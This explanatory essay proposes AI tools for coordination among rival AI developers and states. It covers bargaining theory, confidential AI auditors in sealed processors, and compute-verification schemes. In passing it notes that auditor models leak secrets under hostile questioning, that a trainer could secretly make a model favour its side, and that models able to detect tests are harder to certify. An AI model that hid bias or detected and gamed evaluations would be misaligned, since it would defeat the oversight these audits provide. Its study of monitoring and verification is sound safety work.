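# Aligned AI as a tool for solving the coordination problems that advanced AI creates

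## The problems that remain when AI does what its users want, and the proposal to use AI on them

Aligned AI is artificial intelligence that reliably does what the people it works for intend. Much research on the safety of advanced AI aims for this, since a powerful system with aims of its own could do great harm. But alignment in this sense does not settle how users deal with one another, whether they are companies that want the same customers or states that fear each other's armies. Some researchers have proposed using AI to help with those relations too, by checking whether parties keep their agreements, helping them negotiate, making promises harder to break, producing forecasts that rivals could share and strengthening defences against attack. The proposal is based on older theories, from economics and the study of war, about why parties so often fail to make deals that would benefit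 them all.

### What alignment leaves open

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, counts an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misread an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still be aligned, because the term describes motive rather than skill. An AI that reliably does what its users want must also be skilled. Assuming that future AI will meet this higher standard is generous, but it is useful because any problems that remain can't be blamed on faulty AI.

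Many coordination problems remain even when AI does what its users want. Suppose two frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, are each preparing a new release. Each has an obedient model that does most of its engineering. A full round of safety tests would take three months. The head of the first company suspects that the rival will ship early and asks the model how to release sooner. The model answers honestly that the tests might catch a dangerous fault, and that dropping two of the three months would put the release ahead of the rival's. The head accepts the risk, and the model cuts the test plan as told. The same thing happens at the second company, and both release in the same week. Both models obeyed their orders and hid nothing, yet neither company has gained a lead and the public now has two systems that nobody tested properly.

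A really good assistant might have pointed out that both companies would do better to run the full tests together, and the hope that AI can help rivals cooperate starts from that possibility. But advice to one company does not bind the other. The company head who hears it still has to know that the rival has agreed and will keep to the agreement. The two companies face a coordination problem, in which each party, acting on its own incentives, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have agreed on.

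Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call alignment a "vertical" problem because the human has authority over the machine. The trouble between the two companies is "horizontal" because it involves several human principals whose wishes all count. Solving the vertical problem does not by itself solve the horizontal one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that a single system can meet a specification of good behaviour perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), if AI agents are faithful to their users, their interactions will mix cooperation and competition much as human ones do. People will also adopt such agents partly to get ahead of their competitors, and conflict between fast automated agents could break out sooner and on a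 larger scale.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Several of the catastrophes it lists could happen even if AI obeys its users. A small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, or a state that feared such domination could start a war to prevent it. Competition could also push people to hand over one decision after another to AI until human institutions no longer control anything, even though each system did what its own user wanted.

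### The race as a game

A simple game shows the structure of the developers' problem. Each developer either races or restrains itself by testing fully and releasing more slowly. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is developer A's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table lists the companies' payoffs, so whether the AI is obedient does not enter into it. More capable AI could worsen the dilemma by raising the 5 that a company gets for racing while the other holds back.

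The same table can describe states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, where a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the game describes a possible race more than an existing one. They argue that a race risks defeat by the rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI. Reliable alignment would prevent one form of lost control, in which AI systems turn against their users. People could still gradually give control away to systems that obey them, and alignment would do little to prevent defeat or war.

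Much depends on whether the numbers are right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the view they oppose in a table that ranks the payoffs in the same order (4 for racing alone, 2 each for a mutual race). They argue that a winner might not gain dominance, since rivals can steal a model's trained parameters, sabotage a data centre or bomb it. They also argue that a race raises the chance of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. Their revised table gives 3 for racing alone and 1 each for a mutual race, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

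The revision removes the advantage of racing only when the rival holds back. In that case racing and restraint both score 3, but if the rival races, racing still scores 1 and restraint 0. A developer with any doubt about the other side would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply that one party's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, an effect that no fixed table can show.

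*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) departs further from the prisoner's dilemma and treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does too. Replacing the 5 with a 2 gives the game this form. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore the better choice for A whenever *q* is above one half.

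A tool would have to do different things in the two dilemmas. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, changes what a party believes but not the payoffs. That is enough in a trust dilemma, where the parties lack only confidence that the others will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that knows its rival is holding back still earns 5 by racing, compared with 3 by holding back too. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something reduces a lone racer's payoff by more than 2.

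The rival's own response can do this if the game repeats. Suppose it repeats every month, and a cheated party starts racing the month after it finds out. Over three months, two honest parties earn 9 each. A cheat earns 7 (5 + 1 + 1) if the rival detects it after one month, but 11 (5 + 5 + 1) if detection takes two months. So the speed of detection can decide whether an agreement holds, provided the cheat cannot win outright in the meantime.

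### Why a costly conflict should end in a deal

Both sides know that war is expensive, so they ought to be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that most explanations of war give reasons why a state might find fighting attractive but don't explain what stopped it from getting as much through a bargain.

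To illustrate his argument, suppose that two sides dispute a prize worth 100, which they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, the first side has a 60% chance of taking everything and the second has a 40% chance, but each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 on average to the first side and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. The first side should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. The second should accept any that gives it more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for the first. Both sides are therefore better off with any division that gives the first side between 50 and 70 than with a fight.

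This set of settlements is the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, the prize has the value 1, the first side wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, so the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is 20 in the example above. A settlement lets the parties share what the fight would have destroyed. In Fearon's illustration, the prize is $100, each side has an even chance of winning, and a fight costs each side $20, so both sides do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 than they would by fighting.

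The result needs three assumptions, which Fearon thinks are mild. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. Neither side must enjoy gambling for its own sake. The parties must also be able to divide the prize, or to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. The costs in the formula are relative to the stakes, so a party that cares a lot about the prize has low costs in this sense even if it expects heavy losses.

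The AI race also has a bargaining range. Mutual restraint is worth 6 in total, and a mutual race is worth 2, or 1 for each developer. If the developers can compensate each other, any split of the 6 that gives each more than 1 is better for both than racing. The question is what prevents them from agreeing to such a split.

### What keeps the parties from settling

One obstacle is private information. Each party knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate or conceal them. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians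 had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Fearon therefore insists that ignorance alone does not explain a war, and that one must also explain what prevents disclosure. The same problem applies to AI, which Rendall and colleagues observe is harder to count than planes or missiles. A developer that proved how far it had progressed might reveal to its rival how to do the same.

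Parties can also disagree honestly, since two teams of analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions when the matter is complicated. If both sides are confident enough of winning, neither will accept a settlement that the other would offer. Fearon separated this from his strictly rational explanations, but he suspected it may matter more than secrets about military strength, because he knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances when an opponent stood firm in a crisis.

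Even parties that agree on every fact can face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

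A first-strike advantage has the same effect on the division of the 100. Suppose the first side wins 75% of the time if it attacks and only 45% if the other side attacks. The first side will keep the peace only if it gets at least 75 − 10 = 65, and the second only if the first gets at most 45 + 10 = 55. No division meets both conditions, although both sides would still prefer some divisions to an open fight. A lead in AI that would be permanently decisive would put rivals in this position, and the month-by-month retaliation described earlier would then come too late. A party whose power is growing has a related problem, since it cannot easily make a credible promise not to exploit its strength later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to a United States that may be about to gain powerful AI.

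Fearon's model has two sides, but many real problems have dozens. Ten parties form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, and a grievance within any pair may block an agreement among all of them. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of pandemic preparation. Nearly every country would gain from shared disease surveillance and pooled reserves of supplies. But governments would have to divide the expense fairly when countries differ in their likely harm and ability to pay, and both are hard to estimate. They would then have to resist pressure to keep supplies at home in a crisis. The time, money and effort spent reaching an agreement can cancel out the gain from it.

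Finally, there may be no bargaining range. Fearon discusses prizes that nobody can divide, such as the throne of Spain, whose vacancy led to the Franco-Prussian war. He doubts that this explains much, since states can usually pay each other or bring in other issues. A more likely cause, which he mentions but sets aside, is that leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Suppose that a fight brings the first side's leader a net personal gain worth 15. The leader will demand at least 75 and the other side will concede at most 70, so no deal is acceptable to both.

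Dafoe and colleagues point out that there are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. But this is a count of logical possibilities, and the disputes that reach a crisis are hardly a random sample of them. Dafoe and colleagues also say that pure conflict is rare in the real world, but they present this as a belief.

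### How the proposal took shape

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote their paper to shift AI research toward cooperation. AI had become famous for playing games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. They compared citations and found that 10–15% of the references on multi-agent problems in machine learning research were to situations of conflicting interest, against 2% in economics. They wanted researchers to work on four abilities that cooperation requires: understanding what others want and believe, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. In heavy traffic, for example, one driver would let another cross their lane if they could be sure that the other would not stop in it. They also warned that a group can use cooperative skill to exclude outsiders, and that some of the abilities involved are close to coercion.

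That paper was a research agenda. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt and published in March 2025, turned the idea into a programme. It came from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and "existential" refers to threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. The programme has three groups of tools. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, would help people see what is coming. Coordination tools would negotiate, verify treaties and perhaps enforce some of their terms. The third group would address particular dangers directly, for instance by automating alignment research or screening for new pathogens.

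Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim that people can bring such tools forward by months, or in neglected cases by years, and that this could matter a great deal if the tools then arrive before the dangers they address. People can do this by collecting data to train a negotiating system, writing tests of its performance, persuading AI companies to spend computing power on it, and making the product easy to adopt. A developer can do all this alone, whereas slowing dangerous work often needs general agreement. They therefore suggest that "perhaps around 30%" of the people in the existential-risk field should already make such tools a focus, and that the share could later sensibly pass one half. They also warn that small cliques might use coordination tools to hold power over everyone else, that commitment tools might set off a contest in extortion, and that humanity might bind itself to choices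 before it is wise enough to make them.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit, published a less enthusiastic assessment, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* by Zershaaneh Qureshi. The profile calls the work "sometimes recommended", says that the area is not yet mature, and suggests that perhaps a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should take it up for now. Companies may build many of the tools anyway for profit. Better forecasting might make AI systems better at dangerous kinds of planning, and people with bad aims could use negotiation or prediction tools to seize an advantage. Qureshi still expects more good than harm because she guesses that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding and failed coordination, and few from malice. Her favourable verdict depends heavily on that guess.

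The two recommendations are hard to compare because one is a share of a field and the other is a number of people. Neither comes with a calculation. They also do not provide independent support for the idea, because the profile draws extensively on Forethought's paper, though it notes that Forethought is more optimistic.

In February 2026 Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* began to describe the tools one by one, in enough detail for someone to start building them. The most relevant part, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and that theorems in economics imply parties will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfectly neutral mediator. The title includes "defense-favoured" because general progress in coordination would also help companies collude or plotters stage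 a coup. By October 2026 the idea had entered the study of international relations. Rendall and colleagues list better information, help with monitoring arms control, and binding commitments among the ways AGI might promote cooperation, but add that binding commitments would also create openings for coercive diplomacy.

### Which tool answers which obstacle

The tools address different obstacles, and removing one may leave the others in place. For example, a mediator that finds an ideal treaty is of little use to parties who can't trust each other to keep it.

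| Tool | Obstacle | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI auditor: a model that reads one party's confidential data and reports only an agreed verdict to the other | Private information | A party can prove a fact without giving away the secret behind it |
| AI monitoring of agreements between states | Commitment problem | Cheating comes to light sooner and so pays less |
| AI delegate, which negotiates for one party, and AI mediator, which serves all parties and proposes settlements | Cost of agreement among many parties; private information in part | The parties can explore far more possible deals, and can confide in a neutral system |
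| AI as enforcer or commitment device | Commitment problem | A penalty follows a breach even if nobody wants to impose it at the time |
| Shared AI forecasts | Honest disagreement about what will happen | Rivals start from similar estimates, so that a range which exists also becomes visible |
| AI-strengthened defences | Commitment problem, above all the advantage of striking first | Attack and theft gain less, which widens the set of deals that hold without an enforcer |

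None of these tools directly solves the case where there is no bargaining range. Defences may help at the margin by making a fight less attractive to a leader who would otherwise choose one, and a mediator may find a side-payment that nobody had thought of. But if one party still prefers conflict to anything the other would concede, faster negotiation will not produce an agreement.

Forethought lists its coordination tools roughly from most to least achievable with present technology. Fast facilitation of group discussions and automated negotiation are near the top, and confidential monitoring and verification are last. In a race between two well-informed rivals, the tools at the bottom of the list are the ones they need most. The rivals can find each other and exchange proposals without much help, but they lack a safe way to show what they are doing and a reason to believe each other's promises.

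## An AI auditor that reads secrets and reports only a verdict

Proving that you are keeping an agreement usually requires revealing private records. Suppose the two developers from the earlier example agree to run three full months of safety tests before each release. The first could convince the second by handing over its test logs, training records and code, but those files also contain the methods that make its model good. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, some safety checks need access to a model's internal computations, but developers refuse to give neutral evaluators this access because it could expose trade secrets, and the impasse has stalled credible oversight.

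One possible solution is an AI auditor that reads the files and reports only a verdict. A human inspector could do the same job on a small scale, but would remember what the files contained, might later work for the rival, and could not read millions of lines of code.

### What cryptography can already do

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they own. Methods for solving this and similar problems are called secure multi-party computation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each company describes its customers as a row of ones and zeros, so that 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 stands for a company that sells to the two youngest of five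 groups. The calculation counts the places where both rows have a 1.

The first company writes this calculation as a circuit of simple logical steps, then scrambles its own row and each step with secret keys. The second company gets the keys that match its row through a procedure that hides the row from the first company. It then works through the scrambled circuit without being able to read anything along the way. At the end, the first company supplies a key that unlocks only the count.

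The method works because the parties can write their question as a circuit. Nobody knows how to do that for "Did this company run the tests it promised?" when the evidence lies in thousands of messages, logs and programs. A language model can handle such a question, and in principle the parties could run the model under encryption, but this is very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one method that needs about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards. At that pace, an auditor that reasoned for 1,000 tokens before answering would take about three and a half days to answer one question.

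Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true and reveal nothing else, have a more basic limit. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no such method can cover every check that depends on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. In one of their examples, a buyer wants evidence that a secret molecule works, but cannot ask a laboratory about it without submitting its structure. The theorem does not rule out zero-knowledge proofs for particular checks, and the limit can be avoided if the laboratory signs its answers with a cryptographic key. The seller can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers supporting the claim, but the buyer must trust the laboratory, which sees the secret. Where the judgement comes from a database or an AI model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted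 hardware could do the signing, an arrangement close to the design of an AI auditor.

### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues call their alternative a "trusted capable model environment". They illustrate it with a regulator that wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely, and a business that doesn't want to show its systems. The procedure runs as follows:

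1. The regulator and the business choose a model that both consider capable of the task.
2. They agree on the prompt, word for word.
3. They agree on what may go in. Here it is the system's code and access to its database, which the model may read but not change.
4. They agree on what may come out. The only permitted answers are YES and NO, and a separate filter blocks everything else.
5. The model runs, the agreed answer comes out, and a reset wipes everything the model has taken in.

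The reset keeps the model from carrying memory from one run to the next. With such memory, it might reveal one party's data in a later session or treat a party differently because of earlier dealings.

This gives up the certainty of cryptography. A mathematical argument establishes the security of a scrambled circuit, while the parties to a model-based audit rely on their assessment of the model and the machine around it. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, a thousand random networks and asked whether a proposed colouring ever gave two linked points the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. It did better when it wrote a program to do the checking. Models have improved a lot since then, but an auditor should still leave exact calculations to ordinary code and use its own judgement where nobody can write the question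 as a formula.

Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring allows a fuller answer than YES or NO. Two organisations jointly hire the auditor and write its questions. The auditor reads all of the first organisation's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and sends both organisations a report. The report gives its conclusions and says how confident it is that it had good access and that nobody tried to distort its findings. The operator then deletes the data. The added detail makes the report more informative, but each additional sentence could reveal a secret.

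Forethought thinks the really useful versions would be hard to build because they need very high reliability. It guesses, with low confidence, that early uses will be more modest. A litigant might show that it withheld only legally privileged documents, a firm might prove its viability to investors without sharing detailed accounts, or a manufacturer might show that its goods were ethical without naming its suppliers.

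### The sealed processor and its signature

All these designs need a computer that neither party can tamper with or see inside. A mediator that hears both sides' private terms would need one too. The closest available technology is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that outsiders cannot read and that can prove what code it ran.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the mechanism. The chip encrypts the data that it sends to memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. When a program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to that chip. A distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has already examined.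 This process, called attestation, proves which program started, but not that the program does its job well. The fingerprint must also cover every setting that affects the program's behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed gaps in this coverage when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system.

The overhead has fallen quickly. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran AI safety tests in Amazon's sealed environments, at 2.2 times the cost of running them on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times the cost on the graphics chips that AI usually uses. Newer graphics chips have their own sealed mode, which slows them by less than 7% in the benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. Microsoft already sells confidential AI processing, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gloria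 Z sees customer demand as an opportunity, since companies may build much of the necessary machinery before any treaty requires it.

### What the prototypes achieve

Duddu and He built a working system based on the proposal by Shumailov and colleagues. They ran models of seven to nine billion parameters in a sealed environment and tested three tasks. In the first, several parties ask questions about a document that another party keeps private. In the second, each party holds a private set of records, and the parties learn only which categories their sets have in common. This could let two banks compare types of suspicious account without naming anyone. The third is a search of a private database in which the operator must not learn even which records were relevant.

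Sealing the processor protected little by itself, because the models revealed the secrets in their answers. Duddu and He therefore trained the models to withhold protected details under hostile questioning, and had a second model check every answer and rewrite any that still revealed them. The ranges below cover the three models they tested.

| Task | Hostile questions that drew out a secret, sealed processor only | The same with both defences | Loss of accuracy on general tests |
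|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a private document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 0.6–5.3 points |
| Categories shared by private sets | 49–100% | 2–4% | 2.1–4.7 points |
| Search of a private database | 80–100% | 0–3% | 2.4–4.5 points |

Performance on the tasks themselves mostly held up, although one model's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1. The check increased the time per answer from two or three seconds to about eleven, or about forty if the answer needed rewriting. The signatures added less than 0.2%. Searching took the longest because the model has to read every record so that the pattern of access reveals nothing. At roughly two seconds a record, one pass through 100,000 records would take more than two days, and Duddu and He call anything larger prohibitive.

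The leakage figures are probably too low. Duddu and He counted only secrets marked by an automatic detector, which looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. A frontier developer wants to hide things like a training method, which has no such recognisable form. Also, the model that judged whether an answer leaked indirectly was another copy of the one that had checked the answers, so both may miss the same leaks.

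Restricting the auditor's answers gives a firmer guarantee because it limits how much can leak, however badly the model behaves. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an auditor that can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions releases at most 80 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a company's code, but it can still be valuable, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million. The parties must therefore control the content of the questions as well as their number. Shiina and colleagues warn that restricted outputs may reveal more than intended. Before each disclosure, their system records what will be disclosed, to whom and why. The data's owner can inspect this log, and keeping it added about 0.5% to the time of a task.

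Rowstron also tested the auditor's judgement by asking it whether each of 21 published research programs, treated as secret for the trial, matched the paper that described it. When Rowstron substituted the wrong paper, the auditor answered "no" every time. It also detected that Rowstron's own program lacked the limit on questions described in the draft paper. Its answers to looser questions were less stable. Of 63 answers about whether a program was complete, well made or cryptographically sound, 18 changed between the two runs, although these qualities do not depend on which paper accompanies the program. The trial provides little evidence about secrecy, since Rowstron only imitated the sealed hardware and used a commercial model outside it.

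*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) presents a prototype that runs in real sealed hardware. The two parties sign a plan that lists every input, step and output. Each step is either code that both have approved or an instruction to a named open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and run. A final filter can limit the output to a single bit per run. In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The company receives the totals, and the user can check that it received nothing else. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a similar protocol, in which both sides must sign again before any change of scope.

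The prototype is a demonstration, as its makers admit. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no determined opponent has yet tried to break it.

### One real violation and a hundred false alarms

If violations are rare, most of the accusations made by even a very accurate auditor will be false. Suppose an auditor detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest cases. If it carries out 10,000 audits and only one involves a real violation, it will almost certainly catch that one, but it will also flag about 100 honest cases. Without other evidence, the chance that a flagged case is a real violation is therefore about 1%. A hundred false accusations among rivals could wreck the agreement, and if the parties learn to ignore them, they may also ignore the true one.

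*Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes an appeals process in which a flagged party has a fixed time to clear itself. The party can correct a trivial fault in the data, such as a typing error that set off the alarm, and have the auditor repeat the check. Or it can propose a further question whose answer explains the alarm, for instance by showing that an apparent reference to a public figure is the name of an internal product. The auditor considers the appeal inside the sealed environment, under instructions that both sides have signed. A public log records both failed and successful appeals, so that repeated attempts are easy to notice.

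This could help a great deal. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about one of the 100 false alarms would remain, and both checks would catch the real violation 98% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption, since whatever confused the model once may confuse it again. *Auditor-in-a-Box* argues that a wrongly accused party always has evidence that clears it. That evidence may be in files outside the audit, though, or may be another secret that the party would rather not submit. Every appeal also releases another answer, so the other side learns more.

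Appeals can't correct a missed violation, because nobody appeals after being cleared. *Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests that having an appeals process would let the parties make the auditor more sensitive, which should reduce the number of missed violations. It would also create more work, since with a false-positive rate of 5%, the same 10,000 audits would produce about 500 appeals from honest parties.

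### Whether rivals could trust the hardware, the data and the model

Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech have broken the sealed environments of Intel and AMD. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine and extracts its secret keys, SecurityWeek reported. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat the sealed mode of Nvidia's graphics chips and run AI programs without protection on a machine that still appears sealed. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

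A cloud customer may be able to tolerate this, since guards and locked cages keep most intruders away from the machines. But in an agreement between states, the audited side owns the building, so these protections don't keep it out. Gloria Z also points out that a few manufacturers control the keys behind every attestation. Anyone with access to those keys could in principle vouch for a machine that does not exist, and a government might be able to compel a manufacturer in its own country to help. Outsiders also can't see how the manufacturers design and make their chips.

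One response is to keep the machine where both sides can watch it. Forethought suggests investigating whether two parties could establish exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a stricter setup, in which the parties X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, can erase its memory, and keep it inside a metal enclosure that blocks signals. Gloria Z puts some hope in open chip designs, a few of which are already in commercial products, but expects transparency about manufacturing to come slowly.

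Even a perfect machine can judge only the data it receives. Rowstron's system takes a fingerprint of every file at the start, which prevents the audited party from swapping files during the audit and leaves a signed record of what it provided. The fingerprints don't establish that the files are truthful or complete. Likewise, the prototype in *Auditor-in-a-Box* can confirm that a declared activity took place as described, but it can't rule out undeclared activity elsewhere. *Auditor-in-a-Box* relies for that on a human evaluator with wide access to the company, who returns periodically to look for new questions. States would need some equivalent, such as inspections of data centres.

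The model may be the hardest part to agree on. Whoever trained it could have secretly made it favour their side when enough is at stake. Testing it beforehand gives limited reassurance, because models that can detect tests are harder to certify.

Publishing the model's weights removes some of this suspicion, because both sides can examine the model. Shumailov and colleagues also think that full attestation on present hardware is impractical without an open-weight model. But a party that means to cheat can study its own copy for as long as it likes before the audit. Keeping the model closed prevents this but requires the other side to trust a model it cannot examine. Attestation can show that the same closed model ran each time, but not what its maker trained it to do.

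To keep the benefits of openness, *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes that the plan list several models and that the machine pick one at random when the audit begins. Each party could also add a private filter that checks for manipulation attempts and can send out only a tiny amount of information.

Another answer is to let closed models from several countries vote. Five developers in five countries might each supply a model, with a gate that releases only the majority verdict. Disloyal models could then change the verdict only if at least three of them worked for the same side. The United States and China, for example, might both accept a panel with one model from each of them and three from other countries.

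Voting protects against a disloyal model better than against a shared mistake. Models that learned from much the same text may fail on the same cases, and then five votes are little more reliable than one. Each developer would also have to load its model's trained parameters, perhaps its most valuable secret, into a machine it doesn't control, so it would want much the same assurances as the party being audited.

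## Monitoring an agreement between rival states

Rival states have no court above them to enforce an agreement, unlike two companies that hire an auditor together, and each will suspect any equipment that the other has built. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, and neither may carry out such a run unless the other can monitor it. The agreement doesn't cap either country's progress, but each government learns in advance what the other is building.

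Daley thinks both sides could want this if they expect development to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent and decisive would have little reason to give warning. Daley assumes that a bargaining range exists without arguing for it.

### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 100,000 chips working for 29 days. Such a run would be hard to hide because it needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and cooling, and chips that come from a small number of factories.

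*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared computations produced the models and outputs the owner claims, and that those models meet the agreed rules. They must also confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a scattered collection of chips. The rules in Daley's agreement are simple because they concern an amount of computation. It is harder to establish what the chips did and whether the other side has declared all of them.

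Much of this needs no AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Seals can show whether anyone has opened a rack, and power meters show roughly how hard the machines are working. States have accepted intrusive arrangements of this kind before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

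Inspectors can then use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator records what its chips are used for and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what 71 million of them were used for, the remaining million a month would take almost six years to add up to one run at the threshold.

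AI is useful for checking how chips are being used. A camera can show that a chip is in its rack, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption would reveal the difference when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. Logs, code and records of individual computations are better evidence, but there is far too much of it for people to read. An AI auditor could read it, compare it with what the operator declared and pick out computations that need a closer look.

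### The Glass Perimeter

Sealed processors would protect the evidence during such an audit, but a rival state may not trust them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* therefore proposes a scheme in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the scheme as a working draft to invite criticism. It is nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter" after the optical fibre at the boundary between the two parties.

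Suppose the United States is checking a data centre in China. Guards, sensors and inspections first ensure that the monitored machines can communicate with the outside only through certain optical fibres. Each fibre has a splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together so that the light continues down both. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope to check that it only splits the light.

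One copy of the light goes to an American device inside the building. The device turns each slice of traffic into a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the content. Only the fingerprints may leave. Another splitter gives China a copy of everything the device sends, and China computes the same fingerprints itself to check that nothing else is going out. Chinese equipment also retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light. The American side then checks that the fingerprints came through unchanged.

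China keeps the original data but can't alter it without being detected, because the altered data would no longer match the fingerprints that the United States already holds.

Afterwards, the United States picks fingerprints at random to audit, and China must bring the matching data into a sealed room in the same building. The room contains at least three small computer clusters built from different parts, including one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the fingerprint, reruns the original computation and compares the result with what left the building. It then checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether it used a declared model. If the clusters agree, a short signed verdict goes to both governments and everything else stays in the room.

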